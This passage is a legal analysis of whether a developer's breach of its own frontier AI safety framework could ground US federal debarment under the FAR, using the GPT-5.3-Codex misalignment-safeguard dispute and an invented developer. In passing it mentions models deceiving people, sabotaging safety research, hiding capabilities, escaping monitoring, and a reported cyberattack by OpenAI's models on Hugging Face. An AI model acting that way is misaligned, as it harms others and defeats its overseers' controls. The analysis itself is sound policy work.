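# Whether breaching a voluntary frontier AI safety framework could be cause for debarment from US federal contracts

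## How federal debarment works and what it requires

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks describing the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. The US government can debar a company, which excludes it from new federal contracts, generally for no more than three years. Could an agency debar a developer for breaking its own safety framework?

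Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook that executive agencies follow when they buy goods and services, governs debarment. It also covers suspension, a temporary exclusion during an investigation or legal proceeding. Nearly every agency now applies a rewritten version of the subpart, which the Department of Energy's *Part 9* reproduces. Agencies may debar "only for the causes" listed in section 9.406-2, so an official who thinks a developer behaved recklessly has to fit the conduct under one of those causes before debarring it.

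Section 9.402 requires agencies to do business only with responsible contractors, and debarment is a discretionary way to follow that rule. An official may debar a company to protect the government, but "not for purposes of punishment". The official must judge the company's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can now trust it to deal honestly and perform its contracts. Past misconduct counts as evidence of how the company is likely to behave in future.

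The FAR does not define present responsibility. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which jointly issue the FAR, amended subpart 9.4 effective 17 January 2025. One commenter on the amendment asked them to add a definition. They replied in the Federal Register (2025) that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had considered the matter in 1987 and found a definition unnecessary. They referred the suggestion to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which coordinates exclusions among agencies.

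The nearest guide is the set of standards in section 9.104-1, which a contracting officer applies before each award. Among other things, a bidder needs a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, and the organisation and controls to do the work, including, where appropriate, "safety programs applicable to materials to be produced or services to be performed". Those programs concern what the government is buying. A framework that governs how a developer trains and releases all its models is broader, and its bearing on responsibility is open to argument. The consequences also differ, since a bidder found nonresponsible is refused one contract, while debarment closes off new contracts across the executive branch.

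### Who counts as a contractor

The FAR defines "contractor" more broadly than ordinary usage does. The term covers any person or legal entity that directly or indirectly (for example, through an affiliate) submits offers for or wins a government contract or a subcontract under one. It also covers anyone who does business with the government as another contractor's agent or representative. Both categories include those who "reasonably may be expected" to do these things.

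An AI developer can therefore be debarred even if it doesn't hold a federal contract. If it licenses its models to a cloud company that sells them to agencies under the cloud company's own contract, the developer may well be a subcontractor. Even if it isn't, its sales efforts may make a future bid easy to foresee. A developer that stays out of the federal market altogether has a better argument that it falls outside the definition of "contractor".

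Corporate structure gives a company little protection from debarment. Debarment covers every division of the contractor unless the decision limits it, and the official may extend it to affiliates by naming them and giving them notice and a chance to respond. Two companies are affiliates if one controls or could control the other, or if a third party controls both, and shared management or facilities can be a sign of control. The official may also attribute to the company the "seriously improper conduct" of an employee or director who was acting in the course of duty, or with the company's knowledge or approval, so a developer could not easily defend itself by blaming one executive for approving a release.

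The FAR does not cover grants or other transaction agreements (flexible agreements that the Defense Department often uses for prototypes), the agencies said in reply to a commenter. Grants, loans and similar awards have a parallel exclusion rule, the Nonprocurement Common Rule. A 1989 executive order directed that exclusion under either system take effect in both, according to the agencies' proposed amendments in the Federal Register (2024). A developer debarred under the FAR would therefore also lose access to new federal research grants.

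### From referral to decision

An agency's suspending and debarring official (the "debarring official") decides whether to debar a company. If several agencies have an interest in the same company, the interagency committee decides which one leads before any of them acts.

A debarment case starts with a referral. Every agency must have procedures for promptly reporting and investigating suitable matters and referring them to the debarring official. Some referrals are almost automatic because bidders certify certain facts about themselves. If a bidder reports an indictment, a conviction, a civil judgment or a federal tax debt above $15,000, then before going on with the award, the contracting officer must notify the officials who start debarment cases. That list doesn't include breaching a safety framework, so an agency would have to learn of a breach some other way, perhaps from its own staff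 or a whistleblower.

The official may then send the company a pre-notice letter before taking any formal step. The letter does not exclude the company, and the FAR does not require it. The 2025 amendments added the practice to the regulation as an alternative to immediate exclusion. It is useful in a novel case because the official can hear from the company before deciding whether any cause applies.

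Debarment formally begins when the debarring official sends the company a notice of proposed debarment. The official must describe the conduct in enough detail for the company to respond, name the causes relied on, and explain the agency's procedures and the effect of the notice. The notice takes effect immediately, because agencies must treat a company "proposed for debarment" like a debarred one when they make new awards. The agency that issues the notice has three business days to enter the exclusion in the System for Award Management, the database that contracting officers check before signing a contract.

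Most of the five commenters on the 2025 amendments objected to immediate exclusion. A proposal to debar has no such effect under the Nonprocurement Common Rule, which covers grants, and they wanted the FAR to match. They argued that an official who faces real urgency can suspend the company, and that a risk too small to justify suspension does not justify exclusion by notice either. They thought immediate exclusion especially unwarranted when no court had ruled and the facts still needed a hearing. The agencies kept the rule. They answered in the Federal Register that contracts and grants differ in purpose and sometimes in risk, denied that officials overused the power, and pointed to the pre-notice letter. In *A Long Overdue Update*, Sacilotto, a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, calls it "debatable" whether such reasons justify the difference. The commenters' point has some force for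 safety frameworks, because a developer could contest every fact, with no judgment against it, and still be excluded from new federal contracts from the day of the notice. It would also be excluded from new grants, because the Nonprocurement Common Rule gives effect to a proposed debarment under the FAR.

The company has 30 days after receiving the notice to oppose the proposed debarment, in person, in writing or through a representative. To create a factual dispute, it must point to specific facts that contradict the notice; a general denial is not enough. It must also disclose its affiliates, any other exclusions, and related criminal and civil proceedings.

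If the case rests on a conviction or civil judgment, or if the company's response raises no genuine dispute over the material facts, the debarring official decides on the written record. If no suspension is in effect, the decision is due within 45 days after the record closes, unless the official extends the deadline for good cause. The 2025 amendments clarified that the record closes when the company's time to respond, including any extensions, runs out.

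If there is no conviction or judgment and the company raises a genuine dispute over material facts, the agency must hold fact-finding proceedings. The company may appear with counsel, submit documents, present witnesses and confront anyone whom the agency presents. The debarring official may refer the disputed facts to another official, and may reject that official's findings only if they are arbitrary and capricious or clearly erroneous. In a case about a safety framework, the company might dispute what a test showed, or whether a safeguard was running on the day of release. A disagreement over what the framework's wording required would be harder to classify as a dispute of fact.

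Once a cause for debarment is proven, the company must show its present responsibility and that debarment is unnecessary. The official weighs a list of mitigating and aggravating factors and may decide not to debar. The length of a debarment must match the seriousness of the cause, and the official must take any earlier suspension into account. The official may extend the period, though not solely on the original facts, and may shorten it for reasons such as new evidence or a genuine change of management.

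The agency and the company can also settle. Under an administrative agreement, the company typically accepts conditions and avoids exclusion. The agency must post the agreement in a federal database of contractor integrity records. The company may instead agree in writing to a voluntary exclusion, which takes effect across the government.

Suspension is quicker than debarment and needs less proof. The official must have "adequate evidence" of a cause and must conclude that the government needs protection immediately. Agencies assess the evidence by considering how much information they have, how credible it is, whether the important allegations are corroborated, and what they can reasonably infer. An indictment is adequate evidence by definition. So are official findings of fact or law by federal, state or local bodies, so a state authority's finding against a developer could provide all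 the evidence needed for a suspension. The causes for suspension are largely the same as those for debarment, but they do not include violation of a government contract. An official who wanted to suspend a company over such a violation would have to rely on another cause.

### The three groups of causes

Section 9.406-2 sorts its causes into three paragraphs, and the main difference between them lies in what must have happened before the official acts.

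Paragraph (a) requires a conviction or a civil judgment. It covers fraud or crime in connection with a public contract, antitrust violations in bidding, false "Made in America" labels, and dishonesty offences such as bribery, falsifying records and making false statements. It also covers any other offence that indicates a lack of business integrity or honesty and "seriously and directly affects" present responsibility.

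The definitions make paragraph (a) broader than a reader might expect. A conviction includes a plea of no contest and can include a deferred prosecution. A civil judgment can come from any court with jurisdiction, including a state court, and may be a verdict, a decision, a settlement or a stipulation. It also includes any other disposition that "creates a civil liability" for the wrongful acts alleged. A developer that settled a lawsuit without accepting liability could argue that a settlement must also create a civil liability to count as a civil judgment, and that its own settlement created none.

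No court need have ruled for paragraph (b). The official must find the conduct proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. First on the list is a breach of a federal contract or subcontract, if it is "so serious as to justify debarment". The FAR's examples are deliberate non-performance and a history of poor performance. The rest are narrower:

- violations of the drug-free workplace rules;
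- intentional false "Made in America" labels;
- unfair trade practices;
- delinquent federal taxes;
- a knowing failure by one of the company's principals to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes, False Claims Act violations or significant overpayments connected with a contract;
- false certifications about arms control agreements;
- violations of immigration law on employment, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General.

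The FAR limits "unfair trade practices" to violations of section 337 of the Tariff Act (which concerns imports), breaches of certain export control agreements, and knowingly false certifications about the foreign content of goods. The term does not cover consumer deception, so it would not apply to a developer that misled the public about its safety work.

Paragraph (c) is the catch-all. It permits debarment for any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects the company's present responsibility, even without a court judgment or contract violation. The facts must still be proven by a preponderance of the evidence, because section 9.406-3 applies that standard to every debarment not based on a conviction or civil judgment. But the official must use judgment to decide whether the proven conduct is serious or compelling enough and whether it affects present responsibility, and the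 FAR contains no examples to guide that decision.

None of the specific causes mentions a company's breach of its own published policy. A breach could fall under paragraph (a) only if it led to a qualifying judgment, and under paragraph (b) most plausibly if the framework had become part of a government contract. Only the catch-all is worded broadly enough that it might cover a breach by itself.

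### What exclusion does

No executive agency may solicit offers from an excluded company, award it new contracts or consent to its subcontracts unless the agency head determines that there is a compelling reason to do so. The company also may not do business with the government as another contractor's agent.

Existing contracts can continue unless the agency head directs otherwise. But without a written finding of compelling reasons, an agency may not add work, exercise an option or extend the term. It also may not place orders under the company's Federal Supply Schedule contracts (standing price lists from which any agency can buy) or order more than the guaranteed minimum under an indefinite-quantity contract. A developer with a one-year contract and yearly options would normally finish the year and lose the option years.

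The rule for subcontracts leaves a gap that could matter to AI companies. Under the text that the Department of Energy reproduces, a government contractor may enter into a subcontract above $45,000 with an excluded company only if it has a compelling reason and first explains that reason to the contracting officer in writing. This restriction does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are broadly products that a company sells on the open market and supplies to the government unmodified. A reseller might therefore be able to keep supplying an excluded developer's standard software. It is less certain that access to a model running on the developer's own servers counts as such an item, and the exception does not help where the government must consent to the subcontract.

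### Which text governs in December 2026

There are two current versions of these rules. One is the published FAR, whose *Subpart 9.4* has an effective date of 13 March 2026. The other is the model text rewritten under the "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul", which began with an April 2025 executive order. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes the overhaul as having two phases, interim texts followed by formal rulemaking.

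In the first phase, the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, posted model texts online without publishing them in the Federal Register. Agencies then had 30 days to adopt them through class deviations, which are authorised departures from the published FAR. According to the National Law Review (2026), these deviations made the model text applicable agency by agency. Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that nearly all federal agencies have adopted the model texts.

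The second phase opened in June 2026, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. Part 9, which contains the debarment rules, came in the second release, on 18 September 2026, as part of FAR Case 2026-011, with comments due by 19 October. The proposals gave no date for a final rule. Wiley's tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), listed none at the start of December, when Wiley still expected a last set of four proposals before the end of the year. According to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, the government had hoped to complete the whole process by the end of 2026. That goal looks hard to meet, since each set so far has had a 30-day comment period.

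For now, an agency bringing a debarment case follows its own class deviation, or the published FAR if it has not adopted one. The September proposal is not yet binding. The causes for debarment are nearly the same in either text. The model text raises the threshold for delinquent taxes from $10,000 to $15,000 and adds a cause tied to a contract clause on diversity programmes, but its catch-all has the same wording as the one in the published *9.406-2 Causes for debarment*. That could still change, since the proposed rules in this phase have gone further than the deviation texts.

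## What counts as a breach of a safety framework

A debarring official has to show that a developer breached its safety framework before matching the breach to a cause for debarment. Developers write these frameworks themselves, leave many decisions to their own judgment and can change the text. Some of what critics call a breach may therefore be a disagreement about wording, or a policy change that the developer was free to make.

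Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI publishes a Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI's framework became the subject of an unusually well-documented dispute in which the details of the framework's wording matter.

### What a developer promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

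OpenAI commits to testing its models during development and before deployment. It will not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out the Critical safeguards when it wrote this version, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

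In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A table in the framework lists OpenAI's response:

- security controls that meet its High standard;
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment;
- safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), for large-scale internal deployment;
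- contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

OpenAI makes all the decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Management can overrule the advisory group and still follow the procedure, so an official could not treat the overruling itself as a breach. However, a written warning from the group would be good evidence of what management knew.

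OpenAI also does not promise to keep the text unchanged. It says it is "constantly refining" its practices, and the document includes a change log. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the April 2025 revision was the first since December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, after finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. An official would need to establish which version was in force on the day of the conduct.

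The official would also need to identify the right document, because OpenAI has two. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI 2026) to explain how its practices line up with new legal requirements. That document, not the Preparedness Framework, is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The two overlap, but the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could break its promise to follow one of those practices without departing from the framework SB 53 requires it to follow.

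### Firm commitments and statements of intent

A developer can breach a promise only if it is specific enough to tell whether it was kept. The clearest promises tie a particular act to a particular event, such as halting development when a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI's promise to contribute to better cyberdefence policies is among the vaguest, because it has no deadline or minimum and almost any contribution would satisfy it.

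The central promise about High models is somewhere in between. Safeguards must be in place before deployment, but OpenAI judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Deploying a High model with no safeguards would break the promise, but if outside experts thought the safeguards were weak, OpenAI could answer that it had considered them sufficient. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded, in a passage on levels of assurance, that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the quality of safeguards, but too sweeping about whether a listed safeguard exists.

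OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical is firm, but it lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that the company would release the model with stronger safeguards. To find a breach, an official would have to show that development continued after Astra reached Critical and before OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

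### Four events that critics may call a breach

A developer breaches its framework in the ordinary sense when it fails to do what the text requires. For example, it might find that a model has crossed a threshold and release it without the safeguard promised for that threshold. The developer's own documents may be enough to prove such a breach.

**Acting on a disputed reading.** The developer follows the framework as it understands it, but others think it requires more. In July 2026, for example, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. OpenAI evidently classified the model differently, because it later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical. Whether there was a breach depends on who was right about the criteria.

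A developer that deletes a safeguard from its framework the day before releasing a model without it has complied with the framework in force at release. Customers may feel misled, and an official may think less of the company, but the release is not a breach. An amendment made after the release can't undo a breach. The hard case is a "clarification" published together with the model. One that only explains what the words already meant changes nothing, but one that adds a condition amends the framework at the moment of release, and the official must then decide which version applied.

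A pledge made to a government is separate from a developer's safety framework unless the developer copies it in, and failure to keep the pledge can be difficult to prove. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that the White House had secured from AI companies since 2023. They split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

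A zero on that scale means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had done what it pledged. Most of the pledges did not oblige companies to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A debarring official could ask questions because of a low score, but would need internal records to prove that the company had done nothing. Wang and colleagues also found that the pledges were often vaguely worded, which would make it harder to judge whether a company had done enough.

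### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But in the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, though it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

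The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It reads the framework to mean that High cybersecurity capability requires the misalignment safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed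 the result. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy tests.

The Midas Project replied that such tests could not prove the point, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Calvin wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

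OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the table column that describes risks. The phrase introduces the danger that a model with long-range autonomy could get around the company's own controls, such as monitoring. In the next column, which lists safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a drafter who wanted to attach a condition to a safeguard would normally put the two side by side. But OpenAI still has a respectable argument. It headed the column "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the same row. Misalignment safeguards most obviously address the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI described that risk as depending on long-range autonomy.

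A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, is ambiguous on this point. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model reaches High in any of the three main areas. Read literally, that would include GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI listed the report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so the company could argue that the requirement applies only to models with that ability.

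No regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, but that it followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another company, Hugging Face.

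### What an official could prove

If a debarring official had taken up the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, they would have had to prove the breach by a preponderance of the evidence. Some parts of the case would have been much easier to prove than others.

The official could easily prove which version of the framework was in force, because OpenAI had dated and published it. The official could probably also prove that the model had reached the High capability level, since Altman had said so in public and the standard of proof does not require the "definitive evidence" that OpenAI said it lacked. The company could reply that it had applied the label as a precaution, and the official would then want to see the test results.

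Proving that safeguards were missing would take more work. OpenAI said publicly that the framework did not require them, which isn't an admission that it had none. The official would have to find out which protections were running and compare them with the High standard. Because the table ties the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, the official would also need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff had been using the model, which public release alone would not prove.

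The main obstacle would be establishing whether the framework required the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, which more test data could not show. Internal documents might help, such as earlier drafts, instructions to staff or messages from the weeks before release. If employees had always understood the safeguards to apply to every High cybersecurity model, OpenAI's explanation would look like an excuse invented afterwards, but if they had always assumed the autonomy condition, the company would have a good case that it had followed its own policy.

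An official relying only on public evidence would have difficulty proving that a company breached its framework, and more difficulty proving that it did so knowingly. Knowledge matters because debarment depends on a contractor's present responsibility. A company that knowingly ignored a commitment has given the government a reason to doubt its other commitments, whereas misreading an unclear one may show only that the framework was poorly drafted.

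The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards others judge them by. This is awkward for debarment, because an official would find it easier to prove a breach by a developer that wrote precise promises than by one that wrote vague ones.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has its own voluntary commitments from developers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

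1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

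The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The four layers include no capability thresholds and name no safeguards. A company could set up all four and still disagree with its auditor about whether a model was safe to release. After the signing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said developers would have to make the commitments "more specific", as Duball reports.

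Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) likewise found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. A debarring official therefore could not treat a departure from the accord as a violation of law.

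The accord could still help an official gather evidence. Suppose a company's internal team reports that a promised safeguard is missing, and management releases the model without fixing it. The company has then fallen short of both the accord and its own framework, and the team's report records what the company knew. An external auditor's findings would be even more persuasive. Under the accord, however, those reports go to the company's board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead.

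Two voluntary arrangements from 2026 are separate from the accord. An executive order in June allowed the government to examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but let developers choose whether to take part, Newsday (2026) reported. In August the government and leading AI companies agreed on another voluntary framework, which the government was keeping private, according to Nolan (2026). A developer that joined neither arrangement broke no promise by staying out. If a developer did join one, the government would know what it had agreed to, even where the public did not.

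### An invented case

A hypothetical developer, Corvane, sells a federal agency access to its AI models. In its published safety framework, Corvane states that if a model can attack a well-defended computer network from start to finish without human help, the company will not release the model until a misuse monitor is running. The framework describes the monitor as a system that checks every request and blocks those that seek help with a cyberattack.

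In March, Corvane's tests show that a new model can carry out such an attack. Its safety committee records that the model has crossed the threshold and that the monitor is not ready. The chief executive reads the record and, in April, releases the model to all customers, including the agency, with no monitor running. Corvane has not amended the framework, which is still on its website.

In this base version, the agency's contract does not mention the framework, and no statute requires Corvane to follow it. Corvane has not said whether it complied, and nobody has yet used the model in an attack. The framework states the threshold, the safeguard and the deadline explicitly, so Corvane cannot offer a different reading of them.

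An official could use the framework, the committee's record and the release logs to prove the breach, but would still need a cause for debarment that covers it.

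## When the framework is a term of a government contract

Corvane's contract with the agency does not mention its safety framework. If it did, the debarring official could rely on section 9.406-2(b)(1)(i) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which allows debarment for serious contract violations without a court judgment or a violation of a statute. The section's two examples are a willful failure to perform and a history of failed or unsatisfactory performance.

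### What the official must prove

The official must first identify a term of the contract. The framework does not become a term just because the agency chose Corvane out of admiration for it, or because Corvane broke it while working for the agency. Subcontract terms also count, so a developer that sells through a reseller can fall under this cause by breaking a promise it made only to the reseller, if that promise is in a subcontract under a government contract.

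The official then has to compare what the developer did with what the contract required, which may be less than the framework required. If the contract applies the framework only to models that the agency uses, the developer can release an unprotected model to everyone else without violating the contract. The developer could also argue that the agency waived a requirement if the contracting officer knew that a safeguard was missing but kept using and paying for the model.

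Seriousness is harder to define because the wording is circular: a violation justifies debarment if it is serious enough to justify debarment. Agencies deal with most broken terms through ordinary contract remedies, such as demanding a correction, paying less or terminating the contract. Those remedies would be enough for a safety report that arrives two weeks late. A missing safeguard against cyberattacks is a much stronger case for debarment, since terminating a contract does not undo an attack.

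The official does not have to show that anyone came to harm, but should consider potential harm, among other factors, in deciding whether to debar. The violation also does not have to match either of the FAR's examples. An official could find a single careless breach serious enough to justify debarment, but would have to explain why with little guidance in the FAR's text.

### Willful failure and a history of failure

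Subpart 9.4 does not define "willful". In other areas of civil law, the Supreme Court has read the word to cover recklessness as well as knowledge. In *McLaughlin v. Richland Shoe* (1988), a case about overtime pay, it held that an employer violates the law willfully if it knows its conduct is illegal or shows reckless disregard for whether it is.

Until 2023 the Labor Department used the same word in its own rules, which allowed debarment for "aggravated or willful" violations of certain labour laws on federally funded construction. That year it changed the standard to "disregard of obligations". In *Janik Paving & Construction v. Brock* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the debarment of a paving company that had not paid its workers overtime they were owed. The overtime statute did not mention debarment, but the court held that the department had implied power to impose it.

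*Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007) is a more useful case when a framework's meaning is disputed. A federal statute required insurers to notify customers whose charges they increased because of a credit report. Safeco did not notify new applicants, because it took "increase" to mean raising a price the customer was already paying. The Supreme Court rejected that reading but held that Safeco had not been reckless, because the statute's text gave the reading some support and no appeals court or regulator had warned the company against it.

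OpenAI made a similar defense over GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that its framework required misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. If the framework had been a contract term, the reasoning in *Safeco* would have helped OpenAI, because its reading had some basis in the text even though it was the less natural one. That reasoning would not help Corvane, whose framework explicitly states the threshold and the safeguard. But *Safeco* was not a debarment case, and a debarring official could give more weight to internal messages showing that a company never believed its own interpretation.

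A history of failure does not require bad intent, so an official could point to missed deadlines and poor performance reviews as evidence of one. It can arise under a single contract, for instance if a developer skips the tests it promised for several releases in a row, but a first breach does not count as a history of failure, however grave it is.

A developer that repeatedly broke a safety term might lose its next contract even if nobody had referred it for debarment. Under the model text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contracting officer must presume that a bidder is nonresponsible if its recent contract performance has been deficient. The bidder can rebut the presumption by showing that the causes were beyond its control or that it has taken corrective action.

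### How a framework becomes a term

A framework that a developer only publishes on its website is normally not a term of its government contracts. A contract requires the parties to agree to be bound, but a developer addresses its framework to the public and usually keeps the right to rewrite it. An agency that buys access to a model agrees to specific documents, such as a price list, a specification and licence terms. Unless one of those documents incorporates the framework, the agency has no more contractual right to enforce it than any other reader of the website. A usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with a model, is more likely to become part of the contract because sellers often attach such policies to their licence terms.

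The simplest way for an agency to bind a developer is an express clause, such as one requiring the contractor to follow its own safety framework, as it stood on a certain date, for every model it supplies. If the clause instead refers to the framework "as amended", the developer can reduce its contractual duties by revising the framework. Any ambiguity in the framework also becomes part of the contract, so an agency that wants a particular safeguard would do better to describe it in the contract.

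A contract can also incorporate a framework by reference, which makes the framework part of the contract without copying it out. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most government contract disputes, required the contract to identify the outside document precisely and make clear that the document was being incorporated. A statement that the developer "maintains a published safety framework" would probably fail that test, because it describes the developer without committing it to anything. Kanzawa's *Contract Disputes Recap* discusses recent decisions that include lessons on incorporating terms proposed by a contractor.

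A developer competing for a contract might also promise in its proposal to apply its framework to every model it delivers, and the agency might rank it higher as a result. The promise becomes a term if the final contract incorporates the proposal, or at least that part of it. If the contract instead replaces everything the parties said earlier, the promise is not part of the agreement. The agency might still allege deception if the developer never meant to keep the promise, but it would then need a different cause for debarment.

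Developers that sell through a reseller are harder for an agency to bind. The agency has a contract with the reseller (the prime contractor), which has a separate agreement with the developer. To bind the developer, the agency needs a flow-down, a term that the prime contractor must copy into its subcontracts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI from a provider whose click-through terms it cannot negotiate. If the agency made the company promise that the provider would follow its safety framework, and the provider did not, the company would be in breach but the provider would not, because it had promised nothing.

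### Agreements outside the FAR

The Defense Department buys some of its most advanced AI through other transaction agreements. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling, and Anthropic received one with the same ceiling the following month. The parties negotiate most of the terms, without the standard FAR clauses, so the department could easily include a safety framework or leave one out.

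If a developer violated a framework term in an other transaction agreement, an official would have difficulty relying on FAR 9.406-2(b)(1)(i), because that paragraph covers a "Government contract or subcontract" and the FAR does not govern other transactions. The Nonprocurement Common Rule is a better basis for debarment. It defines nonprocurement transactions to include almost any kind of dealing except a procurement contract, and it allows debarment for violating a public agreement if the violation is serious enough to affect the integrity of an agency programme. Its examples, like the FAR's, include willful failure to perform and a history of failure to perform.

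A developer debarred under the Common Rule for breaking a prototype agreement would also lose access to new FAR contracts, though not from the day the agency proposed debarment.

A successful prototype can lead to a production contract, which may fall under the FAR. The framework would then bind the developer only if the parties carried the term over into the new contract.

### GSA's clause for buying AI

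The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the Federal Supply Schedule, has written a standard clause for AI purchases, 552.239-7001. It released a draft in March 2026 and a heavily revised one in June. At the end of September it issued the final version as a class deviation, effective 19 October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in an update to its schedule contracts set for 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking is still to come.

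The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not require a developer to have or follow a safety framework. Most of its provisions concerned the ownership and handling of government data. It required contractors to supply existing safety documents, such as system cards, on request, and it allowed the government to test AI systems for bias, truthfulness and safety. An agency could learn about a developer's safeguards from these documents and tests, but they would not oblige the developer to keep those safeguards in place.

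The provision closest to a safety framework concerns changes to a model. The March draft gave a contractor seven days to notify the government after identifying a change that materially weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". GSA kept a seven-day notice requirement in the June draft and, Will reports, in the final clause. The contractor may still weaken the guardrails, but it breaks the contract if it conceals the change.

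A breach of that duty could be cause for debarment. For example, a developer might have a misuse monitor running when an agency starts using its model, then turn the monitor off to save money without telling the agency. The developer would breach its framework by turning off the monitor and its contract by not notifying the agency. The final clause also requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer of any material violation within 72 hours, so continued silence would be another breach. If managers knew about the duty and decided not to comply, a debarring official could treat that as a willful failure to perform.

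#### Which developers the clause binds

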